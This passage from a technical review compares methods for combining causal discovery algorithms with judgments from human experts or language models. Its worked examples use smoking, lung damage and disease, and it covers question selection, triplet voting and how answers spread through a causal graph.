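On the largest network, only 3.4% of pairs were disputed. CauTion used about 26,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on that network. Takayama and colleagues' method, which asks about every pair, used about 3 million and had an SHD of 69. Because models may have memorized public networks, Peng and colleagues also built a new one about airport delays, with 15 variables and 23 links. CauTion had an SHD of 2 on it, and the next-best method had an SHD of 5.

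The calibration assumes that the model is as reliable on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, which is doubtful. When the researchers used the model alone to decide every disputed pair, the graphs for Alarm and Win95pts were worse than with a simple majority vote of the algorithms. The researchers suggest that the calibration overestimated the model's reliability on disputed pairs.

### A person in place of the model

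If a person settled the 96 disputed pairs in Win95pts, the work would take about three hours instead of 95. But calibration would add substantially to that person's work. On Alarm, the 30 test questions would outnumber the 23 disputed pairs. CauTion also asks the model each direction question twice, with the variables in opposite order, and ignores inconsistent answers. This check is sensible for a model but less useful for a person, who will remember the first answer.

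A bigger problem is that the answer key comes from the algorithms' agreement. A domain expert is most useful when the algorithms agree on something false, but the calibration would count each correction as the expert's mistake and give their later answers less weight. Questions that experiments have already settled would make a fairer test.

CauTion may also fail to ask a person the questions that only a person can answer. Its vote on direction includes only the algorithms that return an arrowhead. In the smoking example, CaMML's arrow between S and D therefore wins unanimously, although it is an arbitrary choice among the tied graphs. The arbiter's answer is used only if its calibrated trust is at least as high as that of the algorithms. It would be better to send the reviewer every link that PC or GES leaves undirected.

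### Asking where an answer teaches most

Disagreement shows that a pair is uncertain, but not how much uncertainty an answer would remove. *Causal Preference Elicitation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, ranks questions by how much their answers should reveal about the whole graph. Its method, CaPE, starts with at least 500 candidate graphs sampled to reflect the data, each weighted by its probability. A question about variables i and j has three possible answers: i → j, j → i or no direct link.

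CaPE allows for mistakes by the expert. It treats the answer as two decisions, first whether a link exists and then which way it points:

- P(no link) = 1 − σ(β₁a)
- P(i → j) = σ(β₁a) · σ(β₂d)
- P(j → i) = σ(β₁a) · [1 − σ(β₂d)]

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each direction has a score that rises with the strength of that arrow in the candidate graph. The larger of the two scores is a, and the difference between them is d. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how reliable the expert is. After each answer, CaPE multiplies every graph's weight by the probability that the expert would give that answer if that graph were true, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A wrong answer makes the true graph less probable but doesn't eliminate it.

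The expected information gain of a question is

EIG(i, j) = H[Σ w(G) · P(answer | G)] − Σ w(G) · H[P(answer | G)]

where the sums run over the candidate graphs G, w(G) is a graph's weight, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ p log₂ p when measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about what the expert will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the true graph were known, because experts make mistakes. The gain is largest when the candidate graphs make firm but conflicting predictions.

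Suppose that the three tied graphs from the smoking example are equally likely and the expert is faultless, which makes the second term zero.

| Question | If S → D → R | If S ← D ← R | If S ← D → R | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S and D | S → D | D → S | D → S | 0.918 bits |
| D and R | D → R | R → D | D → R | 0.918 bits |
| S and R | no link | no link | no link | 0 |

The first two questions each have one answer with probability 1/3 and another with probability 2/3, so the gain from either is −(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) = 0.918 bits. If the expert answers S → D, one graph is left. If the expert answers D → S, two graphs are left, and a question about D and R separates them. If the expert were right 80% of the time, with errors split evenly between the other two answers, asking about S and D would gain 0.40 bits and asking about S and R would still gain nothing.

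*Causal Preference Elicitation* tested this rule on the protein data, with 11 proteins and 17 links in the reference graph. A simulated expert answered from the reference graph. The table gives the average SHD of the candidate graphs, which was about 28.8 before the first question.

| Questions asked | Largest expected gain | Most uncertain link | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 25.8 |
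| 10 | 23.3 | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| 40 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 17.3 |

With 5 or 10 questions, the rule made less difference than the variation between runs. It was clearly ahead at 20, but 20 questions cover more than a third of the 55 possible pairs among 11 proteins. The rule needed somewhere between 20 and 40 questions to beat the SHD of 17 that an empty graph would have. It looks better on F1 for directed links, which rose from 0.22 to 0.60 after 40 questions.

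A larger test used 50 genes, which make 1,225 pairs. Every strategy got slightly worse at first. A list ranked once by expected gain, before any answers came in, was competitive when few questions were asked, but CaPE was clearly ahead by 100 questions. If a reviewer has only an hour, a fixed questionnaire may therefore work as well as a program that chooses each question in turn.

The simulated experts were also more accurate than many real ones. At the usual settings, they almost never made a mistake on the simulated graphs. Even the expert described as "very noisy" would, by the formula, recognize between 83% and 94% of links and hardly ever report one that didn't exist. CaPE stayed competitive when the simulated expert reversed 15% of arrows or replaced 20% of them with "no link". The larger risk is that a real expert repeats the same mistake, because CaPE counts a second answer from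 the same person as fresh evidence, although it may come from the same false belief.

### Hidden common causes

CaPE's graphs can't represent a common cause that is missing from the data, such as the childhood infection in the smoking example. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (Bazaluk, de Souza da Silva and colleagues, 2023) uses ancestral graphs, which can. They have a fourth option for each pair of variables, S ↔ R, which means that neither variable causes the other but something hidden affects both. This makes the search much larger, since six variables allow about 130 million ancestral graphs, compared with 3.8 million DAGs.

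The method trains a neural network to generate graphs that fit the data, then adjusts the network using the expert's answers. It assumes that the expert is right with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If that probability is 80% and all four options start out equally likely, one answer makes the chosen option 80% likely, and a second matching answer makes it 98% likely. If the two answers conflict, each of the two chosen options is 46% likely. The method can combine experts who disagree if their errors are independent and each expert is right more than a quarter of the time.

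Bazaluk and colleagues choose the pair they expect to have the least uncertainty left after the answer. When all pairs start out equally uncertain, this is also the pair with the largest gain, but otherwise the rule can favour a pair that is already settled. Taken literally, it would start the smoking example with S and R, because every candidate graph agrees on that pair. In early experiments, however, the researchers found the rule much faster than choosing pairs at random.

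With a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time, the method beat standard algorithms on three small graphs after fewer than four answers. Graphs this small have few pairs of variables, so a handful of answers covers much of the graph. The researchers also used GPT-4o as the expert on the protein data, after removing four or six proteins to create hidden causes.

### One score for statistics and confidence

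Zanna and Sano (2026), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, look for routes by which attributes such as sex and race affect income. They rank pairs by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · (MI + PC)/2 + w₂ · σ(confidence) + w₃ · 1.5/(1 + times asked)

Mutual information (MI) measures association of any form, and partial correlation (PC) measures linear association after allowing for other variables. Confidence is the probability the language model gave its previous answer about the pair. The process asks the model about the highest-scoring pair and adds an arrow if the answer is "yes", unless the arrow would create a loop. Pairs that the process never reaches get no link.

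The confidence term has little influence because confidence lies between 0 and 1, so σ(confidence) only ranges from 0.50 to 0.73. New pairs also have no previous answer from the model, so the statistics largely decide their order. Zanna and Sano found that the weight on confidence mattered little on the two public networks they tested.

On simulated income data with 15 variables and 28 true links, the method had an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.47 for the best alternative. It proposed only 17 links, with 79% precision and 46% recall. Asking the model about every pair gave 81% recall but only 33% precision. On Child, which has 20 variables and 190 pairs, the method had an F1 of 0.53 with a limit of 50 questions, compared with 0.36 for the next best method. On a network of 221 variables about nerve pain, however, the method found only 7.5% of the links.

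These scores are probably too optimistic, because Zanna and Sano ran between 200 and 1,000 trials per data set with different settings and chose the best by comparing the output with the true graph. A researcher who doesn't know the true graph can't do this. On the income data, the maximum number of questions mattered more than any other setting, and more questions gave better graphs up to a point.

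The score currently gives a pair higher priority when the model is confident. Using it with a human reviewer would require reversing the confidence term, because a reviewer's time is better spent where the model is unsure. The reversed score would still put confident mistakes at the bottom of the list.

### Links that nobody asks about

If every source makes the same mistake about a pair, the pair looks settled and may never reach the reviewer. In CauTion's results on the Water network, the algorithms agreed on 465 pairs and were right on 92.7% of them, while answering "no link" for every pair in the network would be right 87% of the time. About 34 of the agreed pairs were wrong, and the final graph had an SHD of 39. Even if the arbiter had judged all 31 disputed pairs correctly, about 34 errors would have remained. Across the six networks, roughly 72 agreed pairs were wrong and the final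 graphs had 128 errors, so more than half of the remaining errors were probably in pairs that the arbiter never judged.

Most of the errors on Water were missing links. The final graph had only 44% of the true links, though 91% of its arrows were correct. The algorithms use different methods but the same data, so if a link is too weak to show up in the sample, all of them are likely to miss it. Ankan and Textor's procedure, which asks an expert about pairs where the current graph conflicts with statistical tests, has the same weakness.

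CaPE assigns no value to asking about a link that is absent from every candidate graph. It occasionally makes random changes to the candidates, which could bring the link back, but only if the changed graph is plausible given the data and earlier answers. The tests on simulated graphs were unlikely to expose this problem because the candidates were noisy copies of the true graph.

Sources can also agree on a false link. If the childhood infection were unrecorded, for example, PC, GES and CaMML would all draw a direct link between smoking and disease. CauTion would treat the pair as disputed because the link's direction is open, but the vote that a link exists would be unanimous. Unless the calibration rated the arbiter at least as reliable as the algorithms, CauTion would at most ask which way the arrow points, so a reviewer who knew that smoking harms people only through their lungs could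 not remove the link. CaPE would do better because the candidates disagree about the direction and the reviewer could answer "no direct link".

One safeguard is to show the reviewer a random sample of agreed pairs. On Water, a sample of 30 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one error. On Win95pts, where only about 11 of 2,754 agreed pairs were wrong, the chance would be about 11%. A sample can therefore show that the algorithms' agreement is unreliable, but it is unlikely to find a few scattered mistakes. CauTion already uses 30 questions about agreed pairs to test the arbiter, and when the arbiter is an expert, the same answers could test the algorithms.

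Another safeguard is to ask a language model about every pair and show the reviewer the pairs where the model proposes a link but the algorithms agree that there is none. This could recover links too weak to detect in the data. It would also bring in many false proposals and would not catch mistakes that the model shares with the algorithms.

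## Confirming, pruning and orienting: what the person judges

A person who confirms or prunes a proposed link is judging whether one variable affects another directly. To do this, they need to know which other variables are in the graph. To orient a link, they usually need to know about only the two variables it connects.

### Three questions about one pair

The answer to "Does smoking cause respiratory disease?" is yes, but that doesn't justify an arrow S → R if the graph includes lung damage. The same arrow would be correct for a data set that didn't record lung damage.

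| Question about smoking (S) and respiratory disease (R) | Correct answer | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Does smoking cause respiratory disease? | Yes | S comes before R |
| Would smoking change the risk of disease if lung damage stayed the same? | No | Prune S → R |
| If there is a link, which end is the cause? | Smoking | The arrow can't run from R to S |

The answer to the second question can also depend on how the data record lung damage. Suppose they record it only as "yes" or "no", and among people with lung damage, smokers tend to have more severe damage than non-smokers. Smoking would then affect disease through severity, which isn't in the graph, so S → R would belong in the graph after all. A reviewer therefore needs the definitions of the variables as well as their names.

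To confirm a link, a reviewer should be able to name a way the cause could affect the outcome without going through any other variable in the graph. To prune it, the reviewer has to believe that no such way exists. Because a missing arrow is a stronger claim than an arrow, a reviewer who is unsure should usually keep the link if the aim is to estimate an effect.

Orienting a link is easier because the order of events or a known mechanism often shows which variable is the cause. It becomes harder when two variables affect each other over time, or when something hidden causes both. For example, if two variables were connected only because an unrecorded childhood infection caused both, neither would cause the other, but a reviewer who had to choose a direction would still draw an arrow between them.

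Some prompts for language models allow for this, and a form for human reviewers could do the same. *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026) allows four results for each pair: an arrow either way, a hidden common cause, or no relation. The models reach a result through a series of yes/no questions. In *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025), the prompt lists the relevant independence tests and offers "undecided" as an answer. It also asks for the mechanism behind each direction, the likely result of an intervention and one key piece of evidence.

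Prompts about direct links have to account for the other variables. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) includes all the variables and the links already known in every question about a pair. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) asks whether two variables are directly adjacent, leaves direction for later, and reminds the model that other observed variables may lie between them. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) avoids this need by asking only whether one factor is "upstream" of another, directly or indirectly. Its simulated experts answer on a scale from −10 to 10, where a negative number means the effect runs the other way.

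*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* treats the direction of a link as easier to judge than its existence. Its simulated expert is right about direction 90% of the time but about existence only 70% of the time, which roughly matches how language models did on some of the test networks. The expert also accepts a link if any chain of causes connects the two variables, so an answer counted as correct can still let a false link through. When the researchers let the expert distinguish direct links from chains, precision rose and recall stayed the same, which makes sense because the two versions differ only in how they treat indirect links.

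### A faultless expert can draw a wrong graph

Vashishtha and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. They imagine a perfect expert who knows the true graph but judges one pair of variables at a time. If the expert is asked whether one variable causes the other, and the question mentions no other variables, the expert says yes to every effect, direct or indirect.

The resulting graph always gives the right causal order, meaning a list of the variables in which every cause comes before its effects. But it contains an extra arrow for every pair that is connected only indirectly, so its SHD equals the number of those pairs. The smoking example has one such pair, S → R. The Asia network has ten such pairs and only eight links, so a perfect expert would have an SHD of 10, while an empty graph would have an SHD of 8.

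Vashishtha and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask experts, human or artificial, for the causal order instead of the graph. The order doesn't depend on which variables a question mentions, and it is enough for some purposes, such as estimating the effect of a treatment when there are no hidden common causes. The researcher can then adjust for everything that comes before the treatment in the order. For example, knowing that smoking comes before lung damage is enough to estimate the effect of lung damage on disease.

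However, the order S, D, R doesn't show whether smoking affects disease only through lung damage. A health service considering a drug to repair damaged lungs would want to know that, because smokers might remain at risk after treatment if smoking also had a direct effect. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest giving the order to a discovery algorithm, which uses the data to determine which links are direct. That works if the sample is large enough and includes the relevant variables. Otherwise, a person still has to decide which links to confirm and which to prune.

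### Questions about three variables

A perfect expert asked about pairs never creates a loop, but real people and language models do. They might say that A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, and then no causal order exists. Vashishtha and colleagues try to prevent this by asking about three variables at a time:

1. List every possible group of three variables.
2. For each group, ask the expert to draw a small graph without loops.
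3. For each pair, count the votes for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no link, and keep the option with the most votes.
4. Send ties to a more reliable and more expensive expert.
5. If the combined graph contains loops, remove the links on which the votes were most divided, then read off the order.

A triplet question about S, D and R shows that lung damage is in the graph, so a good answer leaves out S → R. In a larger graph, most triplets that contain S and R don't contain D. If asbestos exposure is the fourth variable, S and R appear together in two triplets. A perfect expert would draw no link between them in the triplet with lung damage but would draw S → R in the one with asbestos, so the vote is tied. With age as a fifth variable, the false link would win by two votes to one. Voting on triplets is therefore a way to get a consistent order, but it shouldn't be expected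 to prune indirect links from a large graph.

Forbidding loops within a triplet can also rule out wrong answers. Suppose a person is wrong about 20% of pairs, with the mistakes split evenly between the two wrong options. If the person has already drawn S → D and D → R correctly, the rule excludes an arrow from R to S because it would close a loop, and the chance of a mistake about S and R falls to 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. But if one of the earlier answers was wrong, the rule may exclude the correct answer.

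Vashishtha and colleagues give a proof that the rule reduces errors on average across the 25 possible graphs of three variables. The proof appears to undercount the errors in cases where the rule makes no difference. With those errors included, the average error rate for the last pair is about 21% with the rule and 20% without it. Any gain in accuracy would therefore have to come from the voting and from seeing a third variable.

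### The test with 15 annotators

To test whether triplets help people, Vashishtha and colleagues recruited 15 annotators who had studied science or engineering at undergraduate level but had no formal training in causality. Three annotators worked on each network with each method, and no annotator saw the same network with both methods. The networks were small, and one, Asia-M, is Asia without the variable that combines two others.

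The table gives average results. The last column applies the formula for the perfect expert to each network. For Asia-M, this calculation assumes that the two diseases link directly to their effects once the combined variable is removed.

| Network | Variables | Loops with pairs | SHD with pairs | SHD with triplets | SHD of a perfect expert with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 5 | 0 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 4 |
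| Cancer | 5 | 0 | 4.33 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Survey | 6 | 0.67 | 6.33 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Asia-M | 7 | 3 | 11.67 | 11.33 | 4 |

When annotators used the triplet method, their answers were consistent and none of them drew a loop. Their graphs also had a lower SHD, meaning fewer errors, on every network, but the difference was negligible on Asia-M.

On Earthquake and Cancer, annotators who answered questions about pairs of variables got the causal order right and had nearly the same SHD as a perfect expert would have. Most of their apparent errors may therefore have been indirect effects, not mistakes about the subject. On Asia-M, they did much worse than a perfect expert, so many of their errors must have come from a lack of medical knowledge, which a different form of question can't supply.

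The comparison also favours triplets because ties went to an oracle that knew the true graph. Vashishtha and colleagues intended the oracle as a stand-in for a domain expert, but no real expert is always right, so part of the improvement may be due to the oracle. Triplets also take more work as graphs grow. Asia-M has 21 pairs and 35 triplets, while a network of 20 variables has six times as many triplets as pairs. The researchers didn't give annotators the larger networks because that wasn't feasible. It would make more sense for a busy reviewer to use triplets only for disputed pairs, choosing a third variable that might lie between the other two.

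### The same test with language models

Language models created far more loops than the annotators did, partly because the models worked on larger networks. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on Child, a network about heart disease in babies, and on part of a network about nerve pain. Each has 25 true links, so an empty graph would have an SHD of 25.

| Method | Child: loops | Child: SHD | Nerve pain: loops | Nerve pain: SHD |
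|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | over 3,000 | 177 | over 5,000 | 212 |
| Triplets, before removing loops | 391 | 138 | 772 | 151 |
| Triplets, after removing loops | 0 | 28 | 0 | 24 |

Most of the improvement came from removing loops, which also removed many links. In the final graphs, 10 of the 20 variables in Child and 13 of the 22 in the nerve-pain network had no links, and the SHDs were about the same as an empty graph's. The order was better than the SHD suggests, since on Child it contradicted only one true arrow. But a variable without links has no real place in the order, so this result gives little information about half of Child's variables.

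A better model didn't solve the problem. When asked about pairs of variables, GPT-4 created more than 10,000 loops on Child and had an SHD of 148. When asked about triplets, it had an SHD of 24 but left six variables without links. Vashishtha and colleagues present as evidence for the triplet method that Phi-3, a much smaller model, had an SHD of 69 with triplets, less than half of GPT-4's with pairs. However, Phi-3's order contradicted 17 of the 25 true arrows, more than the roughly half expected from a random order.

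Vashishtha and colleagues also tried questions about four variables. They saw no noticeable improvement and stayed with three, because four required about twice as many questions on the larger networks. The order was no better with four, but the SHD fell from 14 to 6 on Asia, from 30 to 19 on a COVID-19 network and from 28 to 14 on an Alzheimer's network. Seeing more variables may have helped the model leave out indirect links. That would fit Babakov and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o proposed far fewer false links when asked for the whole graph. A reviewer deciding whether to prune a link should probably see the whole graph too, or at least every variable that could lie between the two ends.

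### Scores, charts and explanations

*CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that displays GPT-4's assessments for a person to judge. The program starts from a graph that the person has drawn or that GES has found in the data. When the person clicks on a link, the program prompts GPT-4 to rate possible causal statements about the two variables from 1 ("not significant") to 4 ("highly significant").

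Each pair gets ten prompts, five for each direction. One of the five is about the effect in general, and the other four combine high and low values. For smoking and respiratory disease, those four questions would be whether more smoking causes more disease, more smoking causes less, less smoking causes more, and less smoking causes less. The program runs every prompt ten times and keeps the most common score.

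A bar chart called the Causal Debate Chart shows the result, with one variable as the cause on the left and the other on the right. In an example about US counties, GPT-4 gave a score of 4 to the statement that poor health affects life expectancy and 2 to the reverse. A reviewer can also use the chart to check the scores for consistency. If more poor health shortens lives, less poor health should lengthen them, and the bars for the opposite claims should be short. The chart is quick to read, but it doesn't show how much the ten scores for a prompt varied.

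These ratings mainly help with orienting. The first question in the smoking table is "Does more smoking cause more disease?", so the bar from smoking to disease should be long whether or not a direct link exists. To decide whether to prune the link, a reviewer needs the program's other main chart, which shows possible mediators (variables that lie between cause and effect) and confounders (common causes of both). GPT-4 labels each one weak, medium or strong and explains its role. If lung damage is listed as a strong mediator and is already in the graph, the reviewer has good reason to prune the direct link, S → R. If it isn't in the graph, the reviewer can keep the direct link or add the mediator.

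In an illustrative scenario, an epidemiologist doubts an arrow from education to opioid dispensing rates. No bar in the first chart reaches the top score, which suggests that the two variables may have a common cause. The second chart lists socioeconomic status as a candidate, with the explanation that wealthier people tend to have more education and better access to clinics that prescribe opioids. The person can direct a link, remove it, or add a confounder or mediator. Dotted lines mark additions that the data haven't confirmed.

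Adding variables in this way can move the graph away from the data. In another scenario, a hobbyist using data on cars from the 1980s adds "engine technology" as a cause of horsepower, because modern engines need less displacement for the same power. Zhang and colleagues describe this as modernizing the graph. The addition is reasonable for someone thinking about car design, but the new links describe cars that aren't in the data.

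A separate panel shows the prompts and GPT-4's explanations and lets the reviewer ask further questions. This helps the reviewer see whether an explanation describes a direct or an indirect effect. In tests with three experts and six students, Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether the charts were useful. A long bar may sway a reviewer who hasn't yet formed an opinion, so it may be safer to show the chart only after the reviewer has given a first answer.

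### Choosing among whole graphs

In *Marrying LLMs with Domain Expert Validation for Causal Graph Generation*, Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues propose a process in which the expert reads a report and selects one causal graph. PC, GES, FCI and LiNGAM each produce a set of links from the same data. A language model then directs the links, looks for more with the help of independence tests, and explains its choices. Finally, a statistical program estimates the effect behind each link and checks how sensitive the estimate is. The report presents all the resulting graphs with the test results and explanations.

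Comparing whole graphs gives a reviewer much more context than a question about an isolated pair, because every variable is in view. But the reviewer has to accept or reject many links together. One graph might have S → D right but include a false S → R, while another correctly omits S → R but reverses S → D. The reviewer would then have to pick the less harmful mistake or edit a graph by hand. A simple remedy would be to highlight the links on which the graphs differ and let the reviewer decide each one.

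The effect estimates also can't show that an arrow points the right way, because the program takes each arrow's direction from the graph. An estimate for smoking and disease can be large even without a direct link, because it may include the effect through lung damage. Castelnovo and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the process on real data or compared it with other methods, so there is no evidence on whether the report improves an expert's choice.

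*CausalSteward* (2026) gives the person a smaller role. A language model acts as a critic of proposed links between groups of variables and looks for arrows that run from effect to cause. If a human expert is available, the critic can ask for confirmation or for knowledge about the context. Its instructions also include the question of whether a relationship holds always or only in some contexts. This is a good question for a person, who may know, for example, that a clinic started using a new test halfway through the study.

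### How researchers question experts without a model

Researchers asked experts for causal graphs before language models could propose them. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe an online workshop about written consultations between patients and staff in English primary care. Three facilitators led discussions among 20 participants, who included patients, health professionals, researchers, health service commissioners and industry representatives.

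The guidance has four phases. In brainstorming, the experts name the outcomes they expect and the factors that influence who receives the intervention. In refinement, they focus on one outcome and start with an arrow between every pair of variables. For each variable, the facilitator asks which of its arrows the group can leave out, and how confident people are that the two variables an arrow connects "are not causally related". In exposition, the experts comment on graphs that the researchers drew from published studies. In reconciliation, the researchers combine the graphs and send them back for approval.

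When a language model proposes the links, one can be absent simply because the model didn't propose it. Rodrigues and colleagues recommend making clear that any missing arrow was removed on purpose, not forgotten. A program for reviewing proposals could do this by recording every pair of variables as confirmed, pruned or not yet discussed.

The workshop also shows how hard this is with real people. In the refinement phase, the groups looked for common causes instead of going through the arrows, and the researchers had to complete the graphs afterwards. The exposition phase didn't fit into the two and a half hours, so participants received the graphs by email, and few replied. The researchers had expected participants to draw on the shared graph themselves, but that was too difficult for people new to causal graphs, so the facilitators drew while the experts talked.

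A language model could reduce this work by drafting the graph, writing a reason next to each arrow and arranging the variables in time order, which Rodrigues and colleagues also recommend. The experts could then spend their time on pruning. However, they would see the draft before giving their own views, whereas the workshop planned to show experts the graphs from published studies only after they had drawn their own.

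The order matters because experts can add causes that the literature lacks. For one outcome, the use of hospital services, the final graph had 15 common causes to adjust for. Seven came from both the experts and the researchers, six only from the researchers, and two, patients' level of English and their digital literacy, only from the experts. Poor English or low digital literacy could plausibly lead a patient to avoid an online form and end up in hospital.

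## How the answers change the graph

A reviewer's answer about one link can also settle the direction of other links, which increases both the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one. Some methods treat the answer as final, some weigh it against the data, and one uses it only to decide which statistical tests to run first.

### How one answer spreads

In the undirected graph S — D — R, the answer S → D also forces D → R, because the data have ruled out a collider at D. Only some answers spread like this:

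| Reviewer's answer | What follows | Graphs left out of three |
|---|---|---|
| S → D | D → R | 1 |
| D → S | nothing | 2 |
| D → R | nothing | 2 |
| R → D | D → S | 1 |

Programs use each answer to orient other links, following rules that Christopher Meek published in 1995. The rule in this example covers any A → B — C in which A and C have no link, and it orients the second link as B → C. Another rule prevents loops by changing an undirected link between A and C to A → C when the graph contains A → B → C. Two more rules cover patterns of four variables. Programs apply the rules until no more links change.

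The rules spread mistakes in the same way. If the true graph is S ← D ← R, the wrong answer S → D makes the rules orient the other link as D → R, so one mistake produces an SHD of 2. The data cannot reveal the mistake, because both graphs are in the same equivalence class.

In a chain of ten variables without colliders, the class contains ten graphs, one for each variable where the arrows could start. Answering that the first variable causes the second sets the direction of all nine links. If the arrows really start from the tenth variable, that answer reverses all nine. A question about the middle link is less risky, since a wrong answer reverses at most five links and leaves the other four open for later questions.

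### Limiting the damage from a wrong answer

Long, Piché and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to control this risk in *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts*. Their method assumes that the expert gets each direction wrong with a fixed probability. The expert first gives a direction for every link that the data cannot orient. The program then calculates the probability of each graph in the class given all the answers. It orients one link at a time, uses Meek's rules to find any other directions that follow, and stops before the risk of excluding the true graph exceeds a chosen limit.

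Suppose the three tied graphs start out equally likely, and an expert who is wrong 30% of the time answers S → D and D → R.

| Graph | Probability of these two answers | Probability of the graph afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S → D → R | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 62% |
| S ← D → R | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 27% |
| S ← D ← R | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 11% |

With a risk limit of 20%, the program would accept D → R, which is 89% likely to be right, and leave the direction of the link between S and D undecided. It would also detect answers that can't both be true. If the expert said S → D and R → D, the two arrows would form the collider that the data exclude. No direction would then be more than 59% likely, so the program would leave both links undecided.

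Long and colleagues tested the method on four public networks, starting each time from the correct equivalence class. With simulated experts who were wrong 10% or 30% of the time, the class shrank, and the method excluded the true graph no more often than the risk limit allowed. Two versions of GPT-3.5 also brought the graphs closer to the truth, but the newer one was overconfident, and wrong edge directions were accepted even under a strict limit. On the Alarm network, the method excluded the true graph even at low risk limits, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous variable descriptions. The limit is reliable only if the assumed error rate is accurate, and that rate is usually unknown for human reviewers too.

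MosaCD, the method in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors*, tries to keep doubtful answers from spreading through the graph. It queries a language model about each undirected link five times, varying the order of the possible answers. A model with little basis for an answer tends to pick the first option, so its guesses change with the order. MosaCD keeps a direction only if it gets a majority of the answers in both orders and doesn't contradict the independence tests. It then spreads the directions, starting with those that have the strongest statistical support, and leaves a link undirected if the evidence is tied.

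MosaCD also relies less on colliders than PC does. PC identifies colliders from tests that find two variables independent, but such a result may only mean that the sample is small. A test that finds them dependent is strong evidence. On ten benchmark data sets with up to 76 variables, MosaCD was more accurate than existing methods based on independence tests.

It would probably not help with the sample of 100 people in the smoking example, however. The one test that separated S from R in that sample did not condition on D, so the recorded evidence still points to a collider. MosaCD would discard a correct D → R answer because it contradicts that evidence.

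### Ankan and Textor's loop

Ankan and Textor consult the expert while building the graph, so each answer affects which question comes next. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a graph, which may be empty, and test every unlinked pair for an association that the graph doesn't explain.
2. Choose a pair with an unexplained association, and ask the expert whether there is an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no link. Ranking the pairs by how much a link would improve the fit can decide which comes first.
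3. Add the arrow. If it creates a loop in the graph, repair the loop.
4. Remove any link that the data no longer need.
5. Repeat until no unexplained associations remain.

If two variables have no link, the graph implies that they are independent once the direct causes of both are known. In the smoking example, all three pairs are associated at the start, D and R most strongly. The expert answers D → R, then S → D. The graph now explains the association between S and R, because the two are independent given D. The loop ends after two questions, so the expert isn't asked about S → R.

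If the expert had been asked about S and R first, they might have said S → R, thinking of the effect through the lungs. Step 4 would remove that arrow once D was in the graph, which protects against a common mistake.

The loop protects less well against wrong directions. If the expert says D → S instead of S → D, the graph becomes S ← D → R, which fits the data perfectly, so the loop ends with the mistake in place. If the expert says R → D and S → D, the graph wrongly implies that smoking and disease are unrelated. The next question is therefore about S and R, and the expert will probably answer S → R. All three variables are then linked to one another, and a graph like that can fit any data, so no further test can expose the reversed link (R → D) or the extra one (S → R).

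Ankan and Textor compared the loop with PC, GES and hill climbing, which changes one arrow at a time to improve a score. They used data from random graphs with linear effects and normally distributed noise. Measured by SHD, the loop was more accurate than the other methods once the expert got the direction of a new link right about two-thirds of the time.

That bar is lower than it may seem. An expert who knows half of the answers and guesses among the three options for the rest is right 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 67% of the time. Such an expert could still improve on the algorithms, provided that the mistakes are random. Real mistakes often aren't random, because one false belief about a disease can make every link to it wrong.

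As a proof of concept, Ankan and Textor also ran the loop with a language model as the expert, using the Adult Income data, a public set of US census records. Nobody knows the true graph for these data, so the run shows that a model can fill the expert's role but not how well. They also built a graphical interface for human experts.

Repeatedly testing the graph against data and revising it with an expert's answers can overfit. With 20 unrelated variables and a 5% threshold, about nine or ten of the 190 pairs would look associated by chance, and each would prompt a question. An expert who can think of a plausible explanation for some of them will add false links. The finished graph will then pass the tests because it was revised until it did. A final check on data held back from this process would be fairer.

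They also warn about hidden common causes. When asked about smoking and disease in the example of the unrecorded childhood infection, the expert can correctly answer "no link", but a graph of only the recorded variables can't represent the infection as a common cause. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* uses ancestral graphs, which can represent hidden common causes.

### The same answers under four methods

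Consider three answers in the smoking example. The first is a false claim that smoking affects disease directly, although ample data show that it doesn't. The second is a correct statement that there is no direct link, although an unrecorded infection makes the data suggest one. The third is a wrong direction, R → D, for a link that the data leave open. Four ways of using the answers would treat them as follows:

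| Use of the answer | False link S → R | Correct "no direct link" | Wrong direction R → D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | drawn | link removed | drawn |
| Equal average with the algorithms | drawn if the source is at least 60% sure | link stays | drawn |
| Claim that tests can block | not drawn | link removed if both directions are forbidden | drawn |
| Order of tests only | not drawn | link stays | no effect |

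A hard constraint forces the graph to match the answer. Takayama and colleagues used GPT-4's most confident answers this way. In Constantinou and colleagues' comparison of constraints, required links helped most on average. But a wrong constraint can also cause errors in the links around it.

Hiremath and colleagues show how bad this can get with four variables. For example, suppose smoking causes lung damage, heart disease and gum disease, which are not otherwise linked, and an expert wrongly says smoking is unconnected to all three. PC only conditions on variables that are still linked to the pair it is testing, so it never checks whether smoking explains why the diseases occur together, and it links every pair of them. Even with unlimited data, the resulting graph has three false links and none of the three true ones.

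### Answers as weighted evidence

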